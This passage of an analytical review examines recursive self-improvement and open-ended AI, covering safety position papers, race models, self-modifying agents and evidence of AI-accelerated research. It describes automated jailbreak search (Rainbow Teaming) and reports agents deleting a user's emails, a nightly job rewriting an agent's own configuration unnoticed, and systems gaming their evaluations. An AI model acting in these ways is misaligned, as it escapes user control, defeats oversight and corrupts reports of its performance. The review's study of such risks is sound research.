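In July 2026, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues published a more demanding version of this position, *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The same five researchers had published an earlier version in 2025 as *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*.

They express the problem of safety approvals that go out of date as a formula. Let h(A) be the harm from an artifact A, and let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is then:

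Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

An artifact passes if its risk is no higher than some limit ε. The approval fails over time if one artifact passes but a later one exceeds the limit. Not every open-ended system will have this problem; the harmless generator of obstacle courses does not. Sheth and colleagues concede that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values.

They also describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Designers of an art program might reasonably accept weaker safety in exchange for more creativity, while a system for drug discovery should explore more slowly. Making designers state these choices is useful. But the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable seems too strong, since a faster and more accurate safety test could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

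Their examples come from OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents do tasks for their users. One agent had instructions to ask before acting, but lost them when the program shortened the agent's memory. It then began deleting its user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. The email deletion is weak evidence about open-endedness, since any agent could fail this way on an ordinary task. The configuration change is better evidence, because that agent was changing the instructions meant to guide it.

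*Position* makes a request of each group involved:

- Funders should urge open-endedness researchers to address safety and provide money for it.
- Open-endedness researchers should make safety a central part of their work, and safety researchers should study open-ended systems.
- Governments should require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended AI.
- Companies should test their oversight and safeguards rigorously and assess catastrophic risks with outside experts.

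It also calls for the public to have a say in deployment. The 2025 version made nearly the same requests, so the demand is stronger mainly in its wording, and that wording is inconsistent. The title puts safety before deployment, and one sentence says researchers must address the risks "preemptively before further development". Yet in reply to critics, Sheth and colleagues say they do not want to constrain development broadly. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from the institute of one of the five researchers, says only that safety research must advance "alongside capabilities".

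Requiring safety work before further development would amount to a pause, while requiring it before deployment would let laboratories continue their experiments. The deployment rule would not address the fear that a self-improving system could become dangerous inside the laboratory. It is also difficult to apply to an agent that keeps learning after its release.

Any version of this position has to specify how much safety work is enough. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group met in October 2026 at an event organized by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. One participant withdrew because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others proposed conditions that ranged from fixing security weaknesses to knowing how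 to align much more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because some pictured a better version of today's AI, while others pictured AI that acted in the world for reasons people could not comprehend. This was one group at an event where most people already opposed the idea, but it suggests that agreeing that safety should come first is much easier than agreeing on what would meet that requirement.

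### Clune's defense of Recursive

In May 2026, after co-founding Recursive, Clune explained why he works on self-improving AI despite the risks. He wrote that he had lost sleep over the question for years and had co-authored a paper in *Science* calling on humanity to prioritize AI safety.

His first reason is that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to nature, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He expects major disruption but thinks the benefits will outweigh it. The possible losses are also enormous, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely the benefits or the losses are. A small chance of a permanent catastrophe might outweigh a large chance of getting cures sooner. Clune himself had written in 2019 that even a small chance of creating dangerous AI deserved serious discussion.

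He then argues that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He promises that Recursive will prioritize safety and expand this work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. The essay does not name a test result that would make the company stop, or an outside body that could force it to. His promise is therefore a statement of intent, much weaker than the approval by a regulator that the restriction proposals require.

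His remaining reason is that open-ended methods can make AI safer. Unlike his other claims, this one already has experimental support, and he cites work by himself and others at Recursive.

### Open-ended methods as safety tests

Before releasing a language model, developers usually try to provoke it into giving harmful answers so that they can fix its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. People are slow at it, and automated methods tend to find one successful trick and repeat it. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used open-ended search to find many different weaknesses. Rocktäschel, who now helps lead Recursive, was one of the researchers.

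The method keeps a 100-cell grid of test messages, with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of persuasion along the other. In each round, a language model takes a message from one cell and rewrites it to suit another. The model under test answers the new message, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the message already in that cell. The message that produced the more harmful answer stays. A message that works for one kind of harm can thus become a stepping stone to a message for another.

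After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the messages in the grid succeeded against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98 percent against two other models. The method did better than a version that wrote each message from scratch, which supports the idea that stepping stones help.

The team then used the results to repair a Llama model. They collected 1,500 messages from 15 runs, trained the model to refuse those from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 from the other three. The share of these 300 messages that succeeded fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent, while the model's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed.

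However, when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the repaired model, 39 percent of the new messages succeeded. This figure better measures safety against a determined attacker, because the new search could adapt to the repairs, while the earlier test messages had been developed against the original model. The team expects further rounds of searching and retraining to help more. But the method can search only the kinds of harm and styles that people put on the grid, and the models were small or are now old.

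Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to remove the limit of fixed categories. One model, the "scientist", generates tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the first. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, generates a new kind of task and writes the code to score it. It discards tasks too similar to earlier ones, then records what the subject consistently does well or badly.

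With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that the scientist judged new and interesting, at about ten cents each. They included puzzles, programming, legal questions and creative writing. GPT-4o failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row, yet it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. About 20 percent of its proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 played the scientist, it found 2,873 tasks, many of them more unusual, which suggests that a tester relying on one scientist would miss a lot.

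People who reviewed the GPT-4o tasks considered 92.2 percent of them clear and valid. To compare the automatic scores with human judgments, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of answers the automatic scorer marked correct that people also considered correct. Recall is the share of answers people considered correct that the scorer also marked correct. The overall result was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The scorer was slightly too generous, and it matched people's judgments less closely on very difficult tasks. These are serious weaknesses in a safety test, because dangerous abilities are likely to involve difficult tasks. The experiments also covered only single written answers, not agents acting over days. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to "augment, not replace" existing tests.

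The two projects are good evidence that open-ended search can find weaknesses that people would miss. Faster tests would also help evaluators keep up with systems that improve quickly. But both projects tested models whose weights stayed fixed during the search, so they don't show that the methods can keep a continually changing system safe. The tools also have uses besides safety testing. An attacker could use the messages from Rainbow Teaming, many of which worked on models they were not designed for. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model could improve itself by training on the tasks their method generates.

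Conitzer raises a deeper objection to relying on AI for safety. If people hand all alignment research (research on making AI do what people want) to an AI, then building that AI is the last alignment work they do themselves, and they have to get it right without its help. This objection applies to a plan in which self-improving AI eventually makes itself safe, but not to tools such as Rainbow Teaming, which leave people in charge.

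### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

Clune wrote in 2019 that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity did not invent soon after gaining the ability. If self-improving AI is just as certain to be invented, refusing to work on it would only leave the work to less careful people. One objection is that this argument assumes rivals cannot agree to stop.

Conitzer examines this with a game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer who starts gets a benefit of 1, and each process that starts causes expected damage r to both developers. If both start and the risks add up, each ends with 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that developer ends with 1 − r and the other with −r. If neither starts, both end with 0. Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does.

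When r is 3/4, each developer therefore gains 1/4 by starting. But if both start, each ends with −1/2, so the choice that is best for each leaves both worse off than if neither had started. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Below that range both developers benefit from going ahead, and above it even a purely selfish developer loses by starting.

The risks may not add up, however. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no further danger, and each developer would end with 1 − r if both started. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. They give quite different results:

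| Expected damage r | If the risks add up | If a second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both benefit | Both start, and both benefit |
| 3/4 | Both start, and both regret it | Both start, and both benefit |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

Conitzer explains the last case with two neighbors who like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that one candle could burn it all down. If one neighbor is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well do the same, but if one won't, the other shouldn't either. Both outcomes are stable, and the neighbors might end up in the worse one just because they have always lit candles. He suspects that AI developers are similarly used to pushing ahead, and thinks they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

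This weakens the argument from inevitability, which holds that a developer might as well join because others will go ahead. That argument makes the most sense when a second process adds no risk. But if the damage is also large enough to make starting alone a mistake, mutual restraint is stable too, and each developer mainly needs to be confident that the other will hold back. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reliable penalty larger than 1 − r would remove the reason to start.

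The game leaves out Clune's argument that careful developers would reduce the damage. It also assumes that both developers agree about r. Suppose one thinks r is 1/4 and the other thinks it is 3/2. The optimist will start in either version of the game, and if a second process adds no risk, the pessimist will then start too. Real developers disagree this much, and Clune is among those who think the benefits outweigh the risks. Assurances between rivals would not stop such a developer, so a ban would have to rely on persuasion or enforcement.

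Other recent work also treats a race as something policy can change. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find that above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources, or ways for firms to commit to restraint can improve the outcome in some cases. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that racing is not always a country's best strategy, and that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence serves the country's own interests.

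These models show that a race is not inevitable, but not that governments will prevent one. Clune could still be right that someone will eventually build self-improving AI, but that isn't enough for his argument, because even a ten-year delay would give safety researchers time to work on the problems that he and his colleagues describe as unsolved.

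## Whether general AI needs open-ended learning

How long a restriction on open-ended AI would delay general AI depends on how far other methods can go. AI has improved enormously in the two and a half years since Hughes and colleagues called open-endedness essential. How it improved is evidence about whether training must be open-ended and, separately, whether the system must choose its own goals.

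Beating a particular alternative shows that an open-ended method is useful. To show that it is necessary for general AI, researchers would have to rule out every good alternative, including those in which people keep choosing the tasks.

### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected that scaling models on passively collected data alone would "soon plateau". They gave no date or measure of progress, and the leading companies have since combined passive data with other methods, so nobody can judge exactly how accurate the forecast was.

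OpenAI came closest to testing it in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on ordinary training with more data and computing power. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 percent of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 9.3 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 87.3 percent. Scaling still improved performance, but reinforcement learning worked far better for hard reasoning.

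Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the acceleration may be smaller where answers are harder to verify.

The forecast therefore looks roughly right about the limits of passive data, at least for reasoning. Its apparent success is much weaker evidence for open-endedness, because the companies mostly added reinforcement learning on problems people had chosen.

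### Who has been choosing the tasks

In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful reasoning more likely. The model generates much of its own training data, but people still decide which problems it attempts and what counts as success.

A large industry now supplies the problems. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire, for example, an expert in cross-border corporate buyouts to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. AI agents increasingly help to make them, even by interviewing the experts, so human-made and generated environments are becoming harder to tell apart.

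The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the results with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, according to the paper, on new, harder tasks that were set by people and have checkable answers.

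Models do less well when the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result gives open-endedness researchers some support, because designing a good evaluation means inventing a problem worth solving, which is close to what Clune's third pillar requires. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may not last.

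The relevance of the time horizons outside METR's tests is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the horizons with internal data on real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, current methods are further from general AI than the charts suggest, so there is a greater chance that they will fall short of it.

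### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems that people had posed long before. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002.

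It is less clear who chose the training problems. The companies decided how to train the models, but AI may have written many of the problems.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that an AI must choose its own ultimate goals to make important discoveries. They also involved invention. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. The results are weaker evidence against the claim about training, since an open-ended process could have produced some of the practice problems. Proving a conjecture is also a different skill from proposing one that occupies mathematicians for 80 years.

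### How much AI-led research contributes

AI also does a growing share of AI research, which is closer to what Recursive has in mind. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much this speeds up the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

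If the contributions simply add, the rate of progress without AI's help would be:

rate without AI = 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)

Here r is the current rate relative to the earlier one, and s is the share of the acceleration that comes from AI. With r = 2 and s = 0.8, the rate without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the earlier one. On these figures, AI's work on AI now contributes more to the acceleration than everything else combined.

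The figures are uncertain. The main estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the index rose only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio objects to the redactions and points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

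The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the effect of AI's extra research labor from the possibility that progress has become easier, for example because reinforcement learning works so well. Someone who doubts the first explanation has to give more weight to the second. Neither explanation requires the AI to choose what to research.

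*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which reports a smaller METR experiment, gives cleaner evidence on one task. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment compares only two models on one problem that METR chose, so it can't show how much AI speeds up research in general.

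*RSI Bench*, released by the company Scale AI in December 2026, tests AI research more broadly. As Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, explain, about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a model's architecture. Each task comes with a working solution for the AI to improve. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves on a hidden test:

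score = (s − b) / (m − b)

Here s is the AI's result, b is the result of the solution it started with, and m is the best result theoretically possible. For example, an AI that raises the share of solved problems from 11 to 74 percent scores 63/89, or about 71 percent.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 percent. On tasks about pre-training, where a model first learns from a large body of data, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. The theoretical best is sometimes out of reach, so a score of 30 percent doesn't mean that the model did 30 percent of a researcher's job. The reasons for failure are more informative than the scores. Models stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts, even though people had already chosen a worthwhile problem for them. But they are improving fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9 percent.

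The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the METR report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Even if that is right, it would not settle whether general AI needs open-ended learning, because AI could do all the research work while people kept choosing the objectives.

Supporters of the training claim have a good reply to this evidence. People at AI companies keep adding harder tasks as models master the old ones, much as POET does for its walkers. A company's staff and models together may therefore form an open-ended system, like the research lab in Hughes and colleagues' example. On this view, open-endedness was necessary, and people supplied it. But this reply gives little reason to let an AI choose the tasks, unless people prove too slow or unimaginative to keep choosing good ones.

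### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment that does hand over more of the work is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, based it on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a machine that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the new system tests each change instead.

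The agent consists of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the program changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

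After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the agents' changes sound like things a human programmer might have tried, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and picking the best.

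Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In the first, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not make later changes better. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. The second version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvement harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks.

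The archive seems to have helped by keeping agents that scored worse than their parents. Two such agents, from rounds 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, and a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

This is good evidence that an archive is useful, but the version without one was a fairly weak baseline because it had to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. A stronger baseline would keep only the best agent so far. Because of the two dips, this method would have missed the path that the archive found, but it might have found another.

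The improvements also carried over to other settings, which makes it less likely that they were tricks for one benchmark. When the researchers switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19 percent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. However, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* acknowledges that the system sometimes gamed its evaluation.

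The same experiment also provides evidence that open-ended learning isn't necessary. On SWE-bench, the best open-source human-designed agent did about as well as the system, and commercial agents did better. A single run of the system also took about two weeks and was expensive. But on Polyglot, the system far surpassed Aider, a human-designed agent whose developer had been testing it on that benchmark for a year. Open-ended search could therefore replace much of the ingenuity that people put into designing agents, though people could also design good agents without it.

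The agents chose which features to add, but people chose the benchmarks and wrote the archive's rules, which the agents could not change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective. They suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to problems its users supply. A user provides a program and a way of scoring it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Language models suggest changes, and the system runs and scores each new program and keeps a varied selection in an archive to build on.

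AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers that uses 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles four-by-four grids with 7 × 7 = 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

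AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. An AI system thus slightly improved the process that produces its successors, but a 1 percent gain is far from runaway self-improvement.

When the DeepMind team let the models modify only the starting program, and never build on earlier discoveries, results were worse on both problems they tried. Keeping earlier discoveries also helped the Darwin Gödel Machine. But people posed every problem and wrote every scoring rule for AlphaEvolve, and later in 2026 other AI systems solved much harder mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's success therefore suggests that its search method is good, but is only weak evidence that mathematics needs it.

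### The successors of 2026

Several newer systems give the AI more control over how it improves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also change the procedure it uses to make changes, and reports gains across several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which extends the idea of stepping stones by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

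*递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports larger gains from other projects. ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 85.6 percent by changing the software around a model. AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and found seven successive improvements, also without changing the underlying model. In a third project, Self-Rewriting, a 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. The method either did not help smaller models or harmed them.

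虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) notes that AIDE² also improved on unfamiliar tasks and cheated less on its tests as it developed. But nobody has shown that the improved version is better at producing the next one, which would make the process speed up. People also still set these systems' goals and control how their results are judged. Wen's review of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), is slightly more positive. It reports that in limited settings, systems have improved how they make later changes, but also that no study has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

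*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer to comparing kinds of search directly. The researchers built a system that turns a model's research ideas into experiments and runs them on a large scale. An evolutionary search over ideas for improving an already trained model reached 69.4 percent, while a standard reinforcement learning method scored 48 percent. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model that produced the ideas, the average quality of its ideas rose but its best ideas got no better, because the model settled on simple ideas. Variety clearly helped on these research problems, which people had set.

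Recursive's results from June 2026 fit the same pattern. On the first benchmark, the aim is to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one chip. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The best earlier solution, from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked together, scored 0.9372. Recursive's system reached 0.9109, and it still reached 0.9344 when it started from a much simpler program. On the second benchmark, it cut the time needed to train a small model from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On the third, it closed 18 percent of the remaining gap to the estimated best possible speed for code that runs on AI chips.

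The first result is impressive because the system was competing against a whole community that had its own AI agents. But Recursive chose benchmarks with clear scores and fast feedback, and it compared its system with earlier records. To find out how much open-endedness contributed, the company would have to run the same system with the same budget, without the open-ended part of the search.

### Agents in generated worlds

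All these systems worked with code or mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Researchers can use generated worlds to test whether open-ended training can produce broader skills, as they did with AdA in a world of simple objects.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional world that a person or an agent can explore in real time. It produces 24 frames a second and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. In principle, it can generate a far wider range of environments than POET. Most of them are recognizable because it learned from video, which eases Clune's worry about overly expressive generators.

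SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced three months later, is an agent that acts in video games and other virtual worlds. Its predecessor completed 31 percent of its test tasks and SIMA 2 roughly doubled that, while people completed 71 percent. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini and first learned from recordings of people playing. DeepMind then let it practice by itself in games that were new to it. One Gemini model proposed tasks, another scored the attempts, and the team trained the next version of the agent on the results. That version succeeded at tasks the earlier one had failed, without further human demonstrations. DeepMind also used this method in worlds that Genie 3 had generated.

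This is probably the clearest case so far of an AI system generating both its tasks and its practice worlds. It shows that an agent can keep learning after the human examples run out. But self-directed practice built on abilities that came mostly from Gemini and from human players. Genie 3 also keeps a world consistent for only a few minutes, which rules out practice on long tasks. The models that proved the theorems of 2026 show that AI can reach a very high level in some fields without learning to move through virtual worlds. Robots and other physical systems may still need such practice.

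As with AdA, whether SIMA 2 chooses its own goals depends on what counts as the agent. The part that acts receives its tasks from Gemini, but the system as a whole sets its own tasks and judges its own success. DeepMind still decided that it should practice and in which games.

### Whether the benefits require self-chosen goals

Some researchers think people can have most of the benefits of advanced AI without building anything that pursues its own goals. The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the Beijing red lines, and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it.

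The system would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how likely each one is. The other would use all the theories to answer questions:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the Scientist AI assigns a probability of 90 percent to one theory about a new drug and 10 percent to another. The first theory implies a 1 percent chance of serious harm, and the second implies a 60 percent chance. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1 percent. The Scientist AI would estimate it at 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9 percent. Bengio and colleagues want this caution because the system could then also judge whether another AI's planned action was too dangerous to allow.

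People would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The system could still speed up research by proposing hypotheses and suggesting which experiments would best distinguish between them.

The proposal conflicts with the claim about goals but perhaps not with the claim about training. A system that kept producing new theories, each helping people understand later ones, would meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Someone could therefore accept that scientific discovery has to be open-ended and still refuse to let the AI choose its own goals.

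Advocates of tool AI make a broader version of the argument. Anthony Aguirre, for example, thinks the narrow or closely supervised tools he favors could provide most of what people hope for from AI. Protein prediction supports this view, since it is extremely useful to biologists. The mathematical results also support it, because mathematicians needed the models only to solve problems that people had posed, though the models may be capable of much more.

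The main objection is that agent AIs may outcompete tool AIs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that a system able to act can choose its own experiments and data, and will therefore learn faster than one that only answers questions. People who use tools also slow them down, so competition favors removing the people. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects companies to choose tool AI voluntarily. But the argument mostly concerns speed and profit, and a system could choose its own experiments without choosing its ultimate aims.

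Bengio's proposal is weak in a different way, because it came without a working system to compare with the best agents. The argument that AI can provide the main benefits without choosing its own goals is strong in fields where people already know which questions to ask. It is weaker for a long research program in which most of the work is finding the right question, and METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests that current AI systems are not good at finding it either.

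### A comparison that would decide the matter

To separate usefulness from necessity, researchers could train copies of the same model in four ways:

| Training | Who chooses new tasks | Who decides what counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | People, before training begins | People |
| Curated | People, who add tasks as the model improves | People |
| Open-ended | The system | People |
| Autotelic | The system | The system |

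The important comparison for the training claim is between the curated and open-ended versions. Outperforming a version trained on a fixed set of tasks would be too easy, since AI companies already keep adding new tasks. Comparing the open-ended and autotelic versions would test the claim about goals.

Each version should get the same total budget, which should cover failed searches, checking results and paying the people who write tasks. In one study cited in 虎嗅网's overview of self-improving systems, checking made up 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the cost, and simple methods could save about two-thirds of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). An outside group should then test all four models on problems unlike those in training. In some tests, the models should have to find worthwhile problems of their own.

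The researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with larger and larger budgets. If the open-ended model stayed ahead but the curated one kept improving, open-ended training would be faster, as Recursive believes, but not essential. If the curated model stopped improving above some budget while the open-ended one continued, that would be strong evidence that open-ended training is necessary. It would not be proof, because someone might later find a better way for people to choose tasks.

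None of the experiments so far makes this comparison. POET's baselines followed a simple automatic curriculum, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's baselines were reduced versions of itself. Recursive's contest with the public project comes closest, because people in that project kept proposing new ideas, but nobody matched the budgets and both sides worked toward the same fixed score. A small laboratory could run all four versions with small models, but the result might not carry over to superhuman AI. People can easily think of new tasks for a weak model, and the claim is that they will eventually run out of tasks for much stronger ones.

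## Whether open-ended search can be controlled and stay productive

Even if open-ended training were the best way to build general AI, people would still have to prevent harmful results without losing valuable ones. Many researchers in the field expect these two aims to conflict. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including discoveries that make weapons more effective. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share with one another. The agency might prevent some harm, but it would probably slow progress badly.

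How much a restriction reduces creativity depends on what the search could have reached through the forbidden results. A restriction can leave creativity unchanged, although the comparison suggests that control always reduces it.

### What a restriction takes away

Suppose a robot is learning to get over a high wall, and it can learn each skill only by building on one it already has. It starts out able to walk. When the wall is smooth, the skills lead to one another like this:

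- walking → hopping → diving → crossing the wall
- walking → reaching → gripping

Diving headfirst can damage the robot, so the designer forbids it. The ban cuts the number of new skills the search can find from five to three (hopping, reaching and gripping). The designer meant to rule out only diving, but the ban also rules out crossing the wall, which was the purpose of the training.

Now suppose the wall has a ledge, so that a robot able to grip can pull itself over:

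- walking → hopping → diving → crossing the wall
- walking → reaching → gripping → crossing the wall

The same ban now removes only diving. The robot can still learn to cross the wall, and the route through gripping has no more steps than the route through diving. In general:

cost of a ban = R − R′ − 1

R is the number of new results the search can reach without the ban, and R′ is the number it can reach with it. The formula subtracts 1 because the ban is meant to block the forbidden result. The ban also blocks 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 other result at the smooth wall and 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 others at the wall with a ledge. This count treats all results as equally valuable, though they rarely are.

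Graph theorists would call diving a "dominator" of crossing the smooth wall, because every route from the start to the far side passes through diving. A computer could quickly find all the dominators in a complete map of the skills, but nobody has such a map for an open-ended search, or knows in advance which results will be stepping stones. The designer therefore has to decide whether to ban diving without knowing whether the wall has a ledge.

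A system under fixed rules can freely explore what they permit only if it can still reach it. With diving banned, for example, the robot is still allowed to cross the smooth wall but has no way to learn how. This complicates the argument by Sheth and colleagues that, although fixed rules cut off part of what a system can explore, it remains open-ended because it can explore the rest freely.

### An experiment that blocked harmful steps

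Biologists have tested how much such bans hinder evolution, using self-copying programs similar to those in Tierra. In a system called Avida, programs make random errors when they copy themselves, and those that can perform logic functions run faster. A program's fitness is roughly how fast it reproduces. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an Avida experiment in which about half the populations evolved the hardest function, checking whether two numbers are equal. Several of the successful lineages had gone through harmful mutations on the way, and two of those mutations had halved the program's fitness.

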